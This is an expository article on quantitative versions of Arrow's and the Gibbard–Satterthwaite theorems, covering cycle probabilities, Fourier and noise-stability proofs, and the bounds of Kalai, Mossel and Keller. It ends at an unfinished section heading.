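# Quantitative impossibility theorems and when approximate relaxations fail to help

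## What a quantitative impossibility theorem adds to an ordinary one

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule can satisfy a given set of conditions on every possible input. The best-known examples come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no acceptable way to combine rankings gives a coherent result in every election. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no acceptable way to pick a winner is safe from tactical voting in every election.

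Both theorems require a voting rule to work in every election, so a rule that went wrong once in a billion billion elections would still count as a failure, even though hardly anyone would hesitate to use it. Quantitative impossibility theorems address this by putting a lower bound on how often a rule must go wrong.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose that n voters each rank k alternatives from best to worst, without ties. The list of all their rankings is called a profile. A rule in Arrow's sense takes a profile and returns, for each pair of alternatives, the one that society prefers. Nothing yet ensures that these pairwise verdicts fit together, and the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that under majority voting they may not. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2022), in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, retells his example with three voters:

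- voter 1 ranks a, then b, then c
- voter 2 ranks c, then a, then b
- voter 3 ranks b, then c, then a

Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 3 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Majority voting therefore ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a, which is a cycle even though each voter's own ranking is coherent.

Arrow wanted to know whether majority voting was to blame, or whether any other way of deciding the pairs would run into the same trouble. He considered three conditions:

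- **Transitivity.** The social preference never contains a cycle, so it is a proper ranking on every profile.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The social ranking of two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two. If some voters change their minds about c, society's verdict on a against b stays the same.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers a to b, society ranks a above b.

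Arrow's theorem is that with three or more alternatives, the only rules that satisfy all three conditions are dictatorships, which copy the ranking of one fixed voter. Most of the difficulty comes from IIA. It requires a rule to rank each pair of alternatives without using voters' rankings of the other pairs, yet the resulting pairwise rankings must be consistent with one another.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

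Here the rule returns a single winner instead of a ranking. A profile is manipulable if some voter, knowing how the others vote, could get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking. A rule with no manipulable profiles is strategyproof.

Mossel illustrates manipulation with the Borda count, which adds up each candidate's positions on the ballots and elects the candidate with the lowest total. Suppose there are two voters, one who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d and another who ranks them c, a, d, b. Candidate a wins with 1 + 2 = 3 points against 4 for c. If the second voter instead submits c, d, b, a, moving her second choice to last place, a's total rises to 5 and her first choice, c, wins with 4.

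The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-dictatorial voting rule under which at least three alternatives can win is manipulable for at least one set of voter preferences. The three-alternative condition is necessary because no voter has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two candidates.

### One bad profile among 6^n

With three alternatives a voter has six possible rankings, so n voters can produce 6^n profiles. For any rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity and is not a dictatorship, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one of those profiles yields a cycle. Ten voters can produce 60,466,176 profiles, so a committee of ten that voted once a day, with rankings drawn at random, might wait about 165,000 years for its first cycle.

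Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, grants that if failures were very rare, one could argue that Arrow's theorem has no force in practice. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, likewise raise the possibility that opportunities for manipulation exist but are too rare to matter.

Some rules fail very rarely. One example can be adapted from *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026), which gives it for a neighbouring problem where a group sorts objects into categories. The rule uses a fixed ranking a, b, c. For each pair, it follows the voters if they all agree and the fixed ranking otherwise. It satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator, so it must produce a cycle on some profile. This happens when all voters prefer c to a, at least one ranks them c, a, b and at least one ranks them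 b, c, a. With ten voters, that is about one profile in 1,060, and with thirty, about one in a billion.

A different construction starts from a dictatorship. On each pair, the rule follows voter 1 unless every other voter disagrees with her. It also satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator in the strict sense. A cycle can arise only if the others overrule voter 1 on at least one pair, and with thirty voters the chance of that is below one in 178 million.

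So relaxing "always" to "almost always" does escape Arrow's theorem. But these two rules are useless, because the first ignores the voters nearly all the time and the other ignores everyone but voter 1. The question is whether every rule that seldom fails is close to a useless one.

### The form of a quantitative theorem

To state that question precisely, one has to supply four things.

A quantitative impossibility theorem adds a probability distribution over inputs, because "rarely" has no meaning until we specify how likely each profile is. The usual choice is impartial culture, which assumes that each voter independently draws a ranking uniformly at random, so every profile has the same probability.

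The distance between two rules is the probability that they give different outputs on a random profile. Under impartial culture, this is the fraction of profiles on which they differ. Two rules are ε-close if their distance is at most ε.

The list of exact solutions contains the rules that satisfy the conditions on every profile. For transitivity and IIA, these include the dictatorships, the rules that always return the same ranking, and some hybrids.

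**A function δ(ε).** This converts distance from the exact solutions into a guaranteed rate of failure.

For three alternatives, the quantitative version of Arrow's theorem gives, for every ε > 0, a δ(ε) > 0 that does not depend on the number of voters. Any rule that satisfies IIA and is more than ε away from every exact solution produces a cycle with probability at least δ(ε).

Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, restates Arrow's original theorem as the claim that the probability of a cycle is positive. The quantitative theorem adds a lower bound on that probability that does not shrink as voters are added. Keller showed that this bound can be δ(ε) = C·ε³ for some constant C, and that no better function is possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

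The theorem must make an exception for rules close to an exact solution because these rules rarely produce cycles. If a rule differs from a dictatorship on a fraction ε of profiles, it returns the dictator's own ranking on all the others. That ranking has no cycles, so the rule's probability of a cycle is at most ε. Combined with Keller's bound, this means that the failure rate of any IIA rule at distance ε from the nearest exact solution lies between roughly C·ε³ and ε, so cycles can be rare only if the rule is close to one that never produces them.

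The list of exact solutions also has to be complete. Assuming unanimity and listing only the dictatorships is not enough, because the rule built on the fixed ranking a, b, c satisfies unanimity and almost never fails, yet is nowhere near a dictatorship. It is close to a constant rule, and constant rules violate unanimity. Filmus points out that this problem comes up both in his own setting and in Arrow's. A condition that excludes a rule may not exclude the rules close to it, which is why quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem usually drop unanimity and list the constant rules explicitly.

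Mossel (2009) notes a connection with property testing, the branch of computer science that checks large objects by random sampling. One can test an unfamiliar rule known to satisfy IIA by drawing random profiles and looking for cycles. If many draws produce none, the rule is very probably close to an exact solution. The exact theorem would not justify this inference, because a random sample would almost certainly miss a single bad profile among 6^n.

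### Three strengths of bound

Quantitative theorems differ a good deal in how much failure they guarantee.

In the theorem just stated, δ depends on ε and not on n, so failures don't die out as the electorate grows. A cleverer rule doesn't help either, unless it is closer to an exact solution. The constant can still be very small. Majority voting has a cycle in about 9% of large three-candidate elections under impartial culture, but Keller describes the value of C from his general proof as extremely low. The bound therefore shows that failures persist, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

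Some theorems guarantee a probability of at least one over a polynomial in n, such as 1/n³. Researchers call such a probability non-negligible, although it can tend to zero as n grows. The known bounds on manipulable profiles are of this kind. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proves that, for rules that treat all alternatives alike, with k ≥ 4, a random profile is manipulable with probability at least 10^(-4)·ε²·n^(-3)·k^(-30), where ε is the rule's distance to the nearest dictatorship.

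A bound like that has to shrink as the number of voters grows. Plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, is far from a dictatorship, yet a single voter can change the result only if the top two candidates are within a vote of each other. That happens with probability of order 1/√n, so with 10,000 voters perhaps one profile in a hundred is manipulable, and the share keeps falling as n increases.

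An inverse-polynomial failure is rare in any one election but easy to find by trying many, because a program that draws random profiles and random misreports needs a number of attempts that grows only as a power of n. For small electorates, though, these bounds can be worthless. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved the most general one, and its denominator contains n^67. For a committee of ten, it is far weaker than the trivial guarantee of one in 6^10. They wanted only to show that the bound is polynomial and did not try to optimise the numbers.

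The exact theorem already implies an exponentially small lower bound on the probability of failure. Such a bound leaves open the possibility that failures are too rare to matter, but it doesn't show that they are, because a weak bound may only reflect a weak proof. Showing that failures can be that rare requires a rule that achieves it. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) shows that when voters in its model influence one another strongly enough, ordinary majority voting produces cycles with a probability that is exponentially small in n. The impossibility then matters little in practice, as long as nobody is choosing the profile to cause trouble.

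### Four choices behind "almost always"

Anyone who claims that a rule satisfies some conditions "almost always" has made four choices, whether or not they have noticed.

**Which condition to weaken.** The theorems above keep IIA intact and let transitivity fail occasionally. The computer scientist Noam Nisan argued for requiring transitivity and asking how badly IIA fails, because a voting system has to deliver a ranking. Mossel's 2022 survey presents Nisan's argument that both approaches give the same answer for Arrow's theorem.

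Suppose a rule F always returns a ranking and nearly satisfies IIA, meaning that for each pair a, b, if we draw a profile at random and then redraw it while holding fixed every voter's preference between a and b, F's ranking of the pair changes with probability at most η. Define a second rule G that ranks each pair the way F most often ranks it across all profiles with the same voter preferences on that pair. G satisfies IIA exactly, and it differs from F on at most a fraction k²η/2 of profiles. Since F never has a cycle, G can have one only where the two differ. But if F is far from every exact solution and η is small, G is also far from every exact solution, so by the quantitative Arrow theorem G has cycles with probability at least δ. Hence η must be at least 2δ/k², and IIA cannot be nearly satisfied either.

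No quantitative impossibility can hold for every distribution over preference profiles. As Friedgut and colleagues explain in a footnote, for any rule, one can pick a distribution that puts all its weight on the profiles where the rule is not manipulable. The distribution is therefore a substantive assumption, and impartial culture, which treats all profiles as equally likely, is a doubtful one. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, call such uniform models highly unrealistic as descriptions of real elections.

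Counting the profiles on which a rule violates IIA treats minor and severe violations alike. Sana and colleagues instead score how badly a rule violates IIA on a given profile. They remove each candidate in turn, rerun the rule, and count how many swaps of adjacent candidates separate the new ranking of the remaining candidates from the old one. A score of 0.9 means that removing a candidate causes, on average, a tenth of the swaps needed to reverse the ranking of the rest. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count scored best of the five rules they compared. The score is useful for choosing between rules, but their version of Arrow's theorem still requires a perfect IIA score on every profile, so it gives no lower bound on the size of the violations.

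*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures the benefit of manipulation in extra truthful votes. Under any rule that treats voters equally and allows every alternative to win, there is a profile where a voter does better by lying than by receiving some number of extra truthful votes. That number is at least k − 3, where k is the number of alternatives, so with ten alternatives it is at least seven. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often a voter can gain this much by lying.

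Even a single theorem can look stronger or weaker depending on the measure used. Friedgut and colleagues consider, for each voter, the probability that a random misreport on a random profile benefits that voter. They show that the sum of these probabilities over all n voters stays above a constant that depends only on ε. This guarantees only that the largest individual probability is at least of order 1/n.

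How small the share of manipulable profiles must be depends on how often the rule will run and how much harm a failure does. A town that elects a mayor every four years can tolerate one manipulable profile in a thousand. Mossel and Rácz mention metasearch engines, which treat several search engines as voters and web pages as candidates. If a metasearch engine handled a million queries a day, the same rate would mean a thousand manipulable profiles a day.

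## How often majority voting produces a cycle, and Kalai's proof for balanced rules

In 1952, the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated that when many voters rank three candidates at random, majority voting produces a cycle in about 8.8% of elections. Doing the same calculation for an arbitrary voting rule gives a short proof of a quantitative Arrow theorem, though the proof only covers rules with no built-in preference between the candidates.

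### Rankings as signs

Each voter says whether she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. We record her answers as x, y and z, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. A voter who ranks a first, b second and c third answers (+1, +1, −1). Three yeses would form a cycle, as would three noes. The other six combinations match the six possible rankings.

Society's verdicts are also three signs, one for each question. Under IIA, each verdict depends only on the voters' answers to that question, so a rule consists of three functions f, g and h, each of which turns n signs into one. Society has a cycle exactly when f(x) = g(y) = h(z), where x, y and z now stand for the lists of all voters' answers to the three questions.

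With three voters and majority rule, we can count the cycles by hand. Society answers yes to all three questions only if each question gets at least two yeses, for a total of at least six. Each voter can answer yes at most twice, so every voter must give exactly two yeses and every question must get exactly two. The other three answers are noes, one per voter and one per question, and there are 3! = 6 ways to place them. Society answers no to all three questions in another six profiles, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

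### Guilbaud's limit

Counting soon becomes hopeless as voters are added, but an identity helps. For any three signs p, q and r, the expression

(1 + pq + qr + rp)/4

equals 1 if the signs are all the same and 0 if they are not. When they differ, one of the products is +1 and the other two are −1, so the total is zero.

Put society's three verdicts into this expression and average over random profiles. If m is the majority function and E denotes an average, symmetry between the pairs gives

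P(cycle) = (1 + 3·E[m(x)m(y)])/4.

So we only need to know how often two of the verdicts agree. A single voter gives the same answer to the first two questions only if she ranks a, b, c or c, b, a, which are two of the six rankings. The product of her answers therefore averages 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The correlation is negative because a voter who prefers a to b has probably ranked b fairly low, so she is less likely to prefer b to c.

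Adding up the answers to each question and dividing by √n gives two totals whose signs are the majority verdicts. By the central limit theorem, these totals approach a pair of normal random variables with correlation −1/3. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, explains how to find the chance that the signs differ. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions at an angle of arccos ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the signs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is Sheppard's formula.

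For ρ = −1/3 the angle is about 109.5 degrees, and the verdicts differ 60.8% of the time. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a cycle therefore tends to

1 − 3·arccos(−1/3)/(2π) ≈ 8.8%.

A large electorate is thus more likely to produce a cycle than a committee of three. The figure depends on voters choosing independently and changes when their opinions are correlated.

### The Fourier expansion of a voting rule

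The central limit theorem works for majority because majority depends only on the vote total. For other rules, Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, found another way to compute the average of f(x)f(y) by treating the rule as a polynomial.

A Boolean function is one whose inputs and output each take two values, here +1 and −1. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, start with majority among three voters:

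m(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If the votes are +, + and −, the first three terms add up to ½ and the last adds another ½, so the result is +1, which matches the majority vote.

Every Boolean function has exactly one expansion of this kind. Each set S of voters has a coefficient c(S), which multiplies the product of those voters' signs. The coefficient equals the average of f times that product, so it measures how closely the verdict tracks the product. For the empty set, the coefficient is the average of f. A rule is balanced if this average is zero, so that each alternative wins half the time.

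The squares of the coefficients always sum to 1, because f² is always 1. One can therefore treat c(S)² as the share of the rule's weight that falls on the set S. Let W be the total share on single voters. A dictatorship f = x₁ has W = 1. Three-voter majority has W = 3/4, with the remaining quarter on the set of all three voters. (O'Donnell and Tan's notes give ½ for each, which is a slip, since it contradicts the coefficients above.)

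### From few cycles to W close to 1

Suppose a rule uses one balanced function f on all three questions. To find the average of f(x)f(y), expand both factors and multiply out. Each term pairs a set S from the first expansion with a set T from the second. If some voter belongs to only one of the two sets, her sign is equally likely to be + or −, whatever the other voters do, and the term averages to zero. Only the terms with S = T survive, and in those each voter contributes a factor of −1/3. Hence

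E[f(x)f(y)] = Σ c(S)²·(−1/3)^|S|,

where |S| is the number of voters in S.

Single voters have the factor −1/3, pairs +1/9, triples −1/27, and so on. To avoid cycles, this average has to be as negative as possible, and −1/3 is the lowest factor available. The next lowest is −1/27. The average is therefore at least −W/3 − (1 − W)/27, and substituting this into the formula for cycles gives

P(cycle) ≥ (2/9)(1 − W).

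Feys (2015), in *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice*, states the same bound in terms of the probability that no cycle occurs, which is at most 7/9 + 2W/9.

Arrow's theorem for these rules follows almost at once. If a rule never produces a cycle, then W = 1 and f = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. Flipping voter i's sign changes f by twice cᵢ. Since f only takes the values +1 and −1, it can change only by 0 or 2, so every coefficient is 0, +1 or −1. Their squares sum to 1, so exactly one coefficient is not zero. The rule therefore either always copies one voter or always opposes her, and unanimity excludes the second case. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis*, a file in a library of formal proofs, sets out this argument for computer verification.

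The bound is exact for three voters, where it gives (2/9)(1/4) = 1/18, or 12 out of 216. For large electorates, we need W for majority voting. Boston University's *Central Limit Theorem and Majority* shows that whenever extra support can never hurt an alternative, a voter's coefficient equals her influence, the probability that changing her vote changes the outcome. Under majority rule, her vote changes the outcome only when the other voters split evenly, which happens with probability about √(2/(πn)). Squaring this and adding over n voters gives W ≈ 2/π, or 0.637. The bound is then 8.1%, compared with the true 8.8%. It falls short because it treats all the remaining weight as lying on triples, when some of it lies on sets of five, seven or more voters.

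The bound is also close to the true probability near a dictatorship. Take again the thirty-voter rule where voter 1 prevails unless everyone else disagrees with her. Here 1 − W is about 4/2^29, so the probability of a cycle is at least one in 604 million. The true value is close to one in 537 million. Nearly all of that probability comes from profiles where the others all prefer voter 1's last choice to her first, but don't overrule her on either of the other two pairs.

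### From W close to 1 to a dictator

The remaining step is to show that a rule with W close to 1 is close to a dictatorship. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Assaf Naor proved that if a balanced rule has W = 1 − η, there is a voter whom the rule either copies on all but a fraction Kη of profiles or contradicts on all but that fraction, where K is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters. A balanced rule with W close to 1 therefore can't spread the weight thinly over many voters.

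Mossel's proof starts by splitting f into its linear part L, which contains the single-voter terms, and a remainder whose average square is η. When η is small, L is close to +1 or −1 on most profiles, so L² is close to 1. L² also equals the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 − η, plus the sum q of cross terms such as 2c₁c₂x₁x₂. So q must be close to zero on most profiles.

By the hypercontractive inequality, a standard tool for polynomials in random signs, the average of q⁴ is at most 81 times the square of the average of q². This means q cannot get a large average square from a tiny fraction of profiles, so the average of q² is at most a constant times η. That average equals four times the sum of cᵢ²cⱼ² over all pairs of voters. The sum would be large if ten voters shared the weight equally, and it can be tiny only if one voter has nearly all the weight. In that case f agrees with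 her vote, or with the opposite of her vote, on almost every profile.

Together with the bound on cycles, this gives Kalai's theorem. If a balanced rule produces cycles with probability δ, then 1 − W is at most 4.5δ, so the rule is within a constant times δ of a dictator or a reversed dictator. Equivalently, a balanced rule at distance ε from every dictator and reversed dictator must produce cycles with probability at least a constant times ε.

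The constants are poor, at least in this version of the proof. Mossel's bound on the average of q² is 20,000·η, and the argument gives no useful bound unless cycles are rarer than about one in 45,000 elections. *On the Φ-Stability and Related Conjectures* (2021) improves the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem and obtains sharp bounds in some cases. The inequality with W has no hidden constant, so for a particular rule it is better to compute W and use it directly.

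Kalai's theorem also allows a different balanced function for each pair of alternatives. For any two balanced functions f and g, the average of f(x)g(y) is at least −1/3. Cycles are rare only when the three averages sum to almost −1, so each must be close to −1/3. All three functions must then be close to dictatorships, and Mossel shows that the dictator must be the same voter in all three.

### Noise stability

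Averages of the form E[f(x)f(y)] also arise when votes are recorded with errors. Suppose voting machines misrecord each vote independently with a fixed probability. Let x be the true votes and y the recorded ones, and let ρ be the correlation between a vote and its record. Then E[f(x)f(y)] is called the noise stability of f at ρ. The higher it is, the less often the errors change the winner.

For rules that treat the two alternatives symmetrically, so that reversing every vote reverses the verdict, one can translate between noise and cycles exactly. Such rules have no weight on sets with an even number of voters, so their stability at −1/3 is minus their stability at 1/3. A correlation of 1/3 means that the machines get one vote in three wrong. If errors at that rate change the winner with probability s, then

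P(cycle) = (3s − 1)/2.

Under a dictatorship, the winner changes only when the machine misrecords the dictator's vote, so s = 1/3 and there are no cycles. Under majority rule in a large electorate, s is about 39.2%, which again gives Guilbaud's 8.8%.

Mossel also gives the stability of a two-stage election, where equal districts vote by majority and a majority of districts decides. With many large districts, s rises to about 43.1% and the probability of a cycle to 14.6%. A third tier would raise the probability of a cycle to about 18%. For a symmetric rule, s cannot exceed one half with any number of tiers, so the probability of a cycle never exceeds 25%, the same as for three independent coin flips. *On the probability of a rational outcome for generalized social welfare functions* proves the same 25% limit for every balanced rule where extra support never hurts an alternative, as Kalai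 had conjectured.

### Which rule has the fewest cycles?

Among balanced rules, dictatorship is the most stable and has the fewest cycles. O'Donnell calls this somewhat disappointing for anyone who cares about fair elections. A natural response is to consider only rules where no single voter has much influence.

An elementary argument gets close to the answer. Suppose that all voters have the same coefficient, as they do under any rule that treats voters alike. The sum of the coefficients is the average of the product of f(x) and the vote total. Majority maximizes this average because its outcome always matches the sign of the total. So W is at most about 2/π for every such rule, and Feys concludes that cycles have a probability of at least 8.1% in large electorates. Kalai had obtained the same bound for rules where all voters occupy equivalent positions, and conjectured that the correct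 bound was 8.8%, the probability of a cycle under majority.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved him right about that figure. Their "majority is stablest" theorem applies to balanced rules where every voter's influence is at most some small τ. For any positive ρ below 1, the noise stability of such a rule can exceed the limiting value for majority only by an error that vanishes as τ tends to zero. No symmetric rule of this kind can therefore reduce the probability of a cycle below 8.8% by more than a vanishing amount, so majority is asymptotically the best of these rules at avoiding cycles.

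The proof replaces the voters' random signs with normal random variables. If no voter has much influence, this hardly changes how the polynomial behaves, provided it is first smoothed slightly to shrink the terms that involve many voters. Christer Borell had already proved that, for normal variables, the most stable balanced function cuts space in half with a flat boundary. A flat boundary corresponds to comparing a weighted sum of votes with zero, and majority is the case with equal weights. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that any low-influence rule with nearly optimal stability is close to a weighted majority.

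The 8.8% bound depends on the restriction on influence. A country of a million people could let three of them decide everything by majority vote. Cycles would occur in 5.6% of elections, fewer than under majority voting by everyone, and the outcome would still differ from each of the three people's votes on a quarter of profiles. The bound does not apply because each of the three has an influence of one half.

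The theorem is less informative than it looks for electorates of realistic size. Mossel and colleagues give an error of order log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ). Under majority rule with a million voters, τ is about 0.0008 and this ratio is 0.28, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while the noise stability is only 0.22. The 8.1% bound is slightly weaker in the limit, but its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for rules that treat voters alike, so it is the one to use for an actual election.

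### Why the balance assumption matters

The balance assumption matters when a rule uses different functions on different pairs of alternatives. O'Donnell points out that the bound with W holds without it when a rule uses the same function f on all three questions. Those questions run in a circle, so a bias towards yes favours a over b, b over c and c over a at the same time, which creates more cycles. The biased rules that people might actually want favour alternatives in a consistent order, which requires different functions on different pairs.

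Without balance, Kalai's argument fails because of the empty-set term in the expansion of E[f(x)g(y)], which is the average of f times the average of g. If f always outputs yes and g always outputs no, this product is −1, far below the minimum of −1/3 for balanced functions. Society then ranks b last whatever the voters think, so any rule for deciding between a and c avoids cycles, including majority voting, under which no voter is a dictator.

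Less extreme versions are common. Suppose 100 voters keep a default order a, b, c unless at least two-thirds of them want to reverse a pair. Under impartial culture, they would overturn the default on a given pair roughly once in 2,000 elections. Cycles are even rarer, and the rule is far from a dictatorship, but Kalai's theorem does not apply to it.

The rest of the theorem also fails if one just adds the constant rules to the list of exact solutions. Unbalanced rules are why Keller's general bound is cubic in ε rather than proportional to it. The examples showing that the cubic bound is needed fix the outcome on one pair and nearly fix it on the other two. At a distance of 0.01 from the exact solutions, and ignoring constants, they produce a cycle in one election in a million, while a balanced rule would produce one in every hundred.

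## The quantitative Arrow theorem for all rules

To extend Kalai's theorem from balanced rules to every rule that satisfies IIA, Mossel had to find all the rules that never produce a cycle, including those that unanimity normally excludes.

### The rules that never produce a cycle

Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, showed that every such rule sorts the alternatives into tiers. The order of the tiers is the same on every profile. What the rule can do inside a tier depends on the tier's size:

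- A tier of one leaves nothing to decide.
- In a tier of two, the rule can use any method that lets each alternative win on some profile, such as a majority vote.
- In a tier of three or more, the rule copies one voter's ranking or reverses it.

Suppose a council always ranks two road projects above three parks. It can rank the roads by majority vote, but a single councillor must determine the order of the parks.

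With three alternatives, either one voter dictates the whole ranking, perhaps in reverse, or one alternative always finishes first or always finishes last. Unanimity forces all the alternatives into a single tier, which leaves only the dictatorships. Under the weaker condition that, for any two alternatives, each finishes above the other on some profile, the rule must be a dictatorship or a reversed dictatorship.

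The proof uses pivotal voters. A voter is pivotal for a pair if, for some votes by the others, changing her ranking of that pair changes society's ranking of it. The key lemma, which Mossel credits to Salvador Barberà, is that an IIA rule must produce a cycle for some combination of votes if one voter is pivotal for a against b and a different voter is pivotal for b against c.

Call these voters Ann and Bob. Fix everyone else's votes so that both are pivotal at once. This is possible because Ann's power depends on the answers to the first question and Bob's on the answers to the second, and any two answers fit into some ranking. Ann and Bob then vote as follows:

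| | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | free | the answer that keeps Bob pivotal | opposite of her second answer |
| Bob | the answer that keeps Ann pivotal | free | opposite of his first answer |

Ann and Bob have each given two opposite answers, so each has a valid ranking whatever their free answer is. Neither free answer affects society's third verdict. Ann can therefore choose her free answer to make the first verdict match the third, and Bob can choose his to make the second match it too. All three verdicts are then equal, so society's preferences form a cycle.

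### The theorem and the cases in its proof

Mossel proved that, for three alternatives and any number of voters, an IIA rule with a cycle probability below δ(ε) is ε-close to a tiered rule, the tiered rules being the exact solutions. Applying this to each set of three among k alternatives gives the same theorem with δ(ε/k²).

The theorem explains why the rule with a default order and a two-thirds threshold has so few cycles, since that rule is close to the one that always returns a, b, c. A rule must produce cycles with probability at least δ(ε) if every alternative finishes above every other at least a fraction ε of the time and the rule is more than ε from every dictatorship and reversed dictatorship.

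The proof uses a small threshold τ. A voter is influential on a pair if her influence on it is above τ. If one voter is influential on two pairs and another voter is influential on any pair, then two different voters are influential on two different pairs. Otherwise, either only one voter is influential, or no voter is influential on more than one pair.

### Two influential voters

Suppose Ann's influence on a against b and Bob's influence on b against c are both above τ, so each is pivotal in more than a fraction τ of random elections. The exact proof could choose the other votes to make both pivotal at once. In the quantitative proof this has to happen by chance, and two events that each have a probability of 1% might never occur together.

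A result of Christer Borell, called reverse hypercontractivity, excludes this. Let x and y be two random lists of n signs, where the entries for different voters are independent and the two entries for the same voter have a correlation of at most ρ in absolute value. If A and B are any sets of lists that each have a probability of at least τ, then

P(x is in A and y is in B) ≥ τ^(2/(1−ρ)).

The number of voters does not appear. Roughly, knowing a voter's first answer leaves some doubt about her second, and over many voters this doubt is enough to give y some chance of landing in any set that isn't tiny. If ρ were 1, there would be no doubt, the sets could be disjoint, and the exponent would be infinite. (Ordinary hypercontractivity gives upper bounds on such probabilities.)

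For random rankings ρ is 1/3, so Ann and Bob are both pivotal with probability at least τ³. When they are, some pair of rankings for them completes a cycle with the other votes, and they have that pair with probability 1/36. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least τ³/36. If both influences are 10%, that is at least one election in 36,000.

This case already gives a weaker theorem. If every voter's influence on a pair is below τ = ε/n, the influences add up to less than ε, and the outcome on the pair is within 2ε of a constant. Rules without two influential voters are then easy to compare with tiered rules. Mossel concludes that, for ε below 1/324, an IIA rule on three alternatives that is more than 10ε from every tiered rule has cycles with probability at least ε³/(36n³).

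The factor of n³ makes this bound weak for large electorates. Under majority voting with 10,000 voters, each voter has an influence of about 0.8%. The argument about Ann and Bob then guarantees a cycle in at least one election in 71 million, while the true figure is close to 8.8%.

### No influential voters

To get a bound that doesn't shrink, Mossel had to handle rules where many voters each have a little influence. He replaced the votes with normal random variables, which represent the averages of large groups of voters. The variables for any two of the three questions have correlation −1/3, as individual voters' answers do. Mossel's 2022 survey points out that this version has no dictators, because no single voter can be distinguished in an average. A rule can avoid cycles only by keeping one alternative almost always at the top or almost always at the bottom. If no alternative is in either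 position with probability above 1 − ε, cycles have probability at least (ε/2)^18.

The exponent 18 comes from using the reverse inequality twice. In the hardest case, one verdict is almost always yes and the other two are each yes with probability at least ε/2. The first use shows that those two are both yes with probability at least (ε/2)³. The second adds the remaining verdict by comparing it with the other two jointly. The correlation ρ in this comparison is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the exponent 2/(1−ρ) is less than 6. Multiplying the exponents gives 3 × 6 = 18.

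The "majority is stablest" theorem extends this result to real votes. Kalai's formula writes the probability of a cycle as a sum of terms like E[f(x)g(y)]. Mossel uses a version of the theorem that allows each voter to be influential on at most one pair. Under this condition, each term is at least as large, up to a small error, as it would be if f and g were threshold functions, which output yes when enough voters vote yes. In a large electorate, threshold functions behave like their Gaussian counterparts, so the lower bound on the probability of a cycle applies.

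This step also makes the bound very weak. For the error to be small compared with a cycle probability of order ε^20, τ has to be about exp(−C/ε^21), where the extra power of ε absorbs some logarithms. When there are two influential voters, the cycle probability is then only guaranteed to be at least τ³/36, so the whole theorem has δ(ε) = exp(−C/ε^21).

### One influential voter

Here Mossel fixes the influential voter's ranking. This splits the rule into six rules for the remaining voters, one for each ranking she might have, and none of these has an influential voter. If any of the six produces cycles with probability δ, the full rule does so with probability at least δ/6.

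If none of them does, each of the six almost always places some alternative at the top or bottom. Replacing each almost constant verdict with an exact constant gives a rule that never produces a cycle. This rule must therefore be one of the tiered rules, and the original is within 9ε of it. A dictatorship is the simplest example, since fixing the dictator's ranking makes all three verdicts constant.

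### From an exponential bound to a cubic one

Mossel expected the true δ to be a fixed power of ε, and within months Keller proved it. The known bounds for three alternatives are:

| Result | Rules covered | Cycle probability at distance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai | balanced IIA rules | at least a constant times ε |
| Mossel, main theorem | all IIA rules | at least exp(−C/ε^21) |
| Mossel, for very small ε | all IIA rules | at least ε³/(36,000n³) |
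| Keller | all IIA rules | at least a constant times ε³ |

Keller focused on rules where the outcome for some pair of alternatives is nearly constant. He wrote the probability of a cycle as two positive terms minus a third. He then showed that the positive terms are larger, using reverse hypercontractivity to bound them from below and ordinary hypercontractivity to bound the third from above. For k alternatives, the lower bound on this probability becomes C(ε/k²)³.

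The constant is extremely small. Keller's argument works for rules within 2^(−500,003) of a tiered rule, where it gives a cycle probability of at least ε³/50,000. For rules further away he uses Mossel's theorem, which yields a constant of exp(−C′·2^10,500,063), where C′ is the constant from that theorem. This doesn't affect the dependence on ε, but it makes the bound too small to be useful for a rule at a distance of, say, 3%. For such a rule with 100 voters, Mossel's polynomial bound gives a cycle probability of at least about one in 1.3 quadrillion. Keller acknowledges that the polynomial bound can be stronger when n is fairly small and ε is tiny, because its constant is much better.

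### Why the bound is cubic

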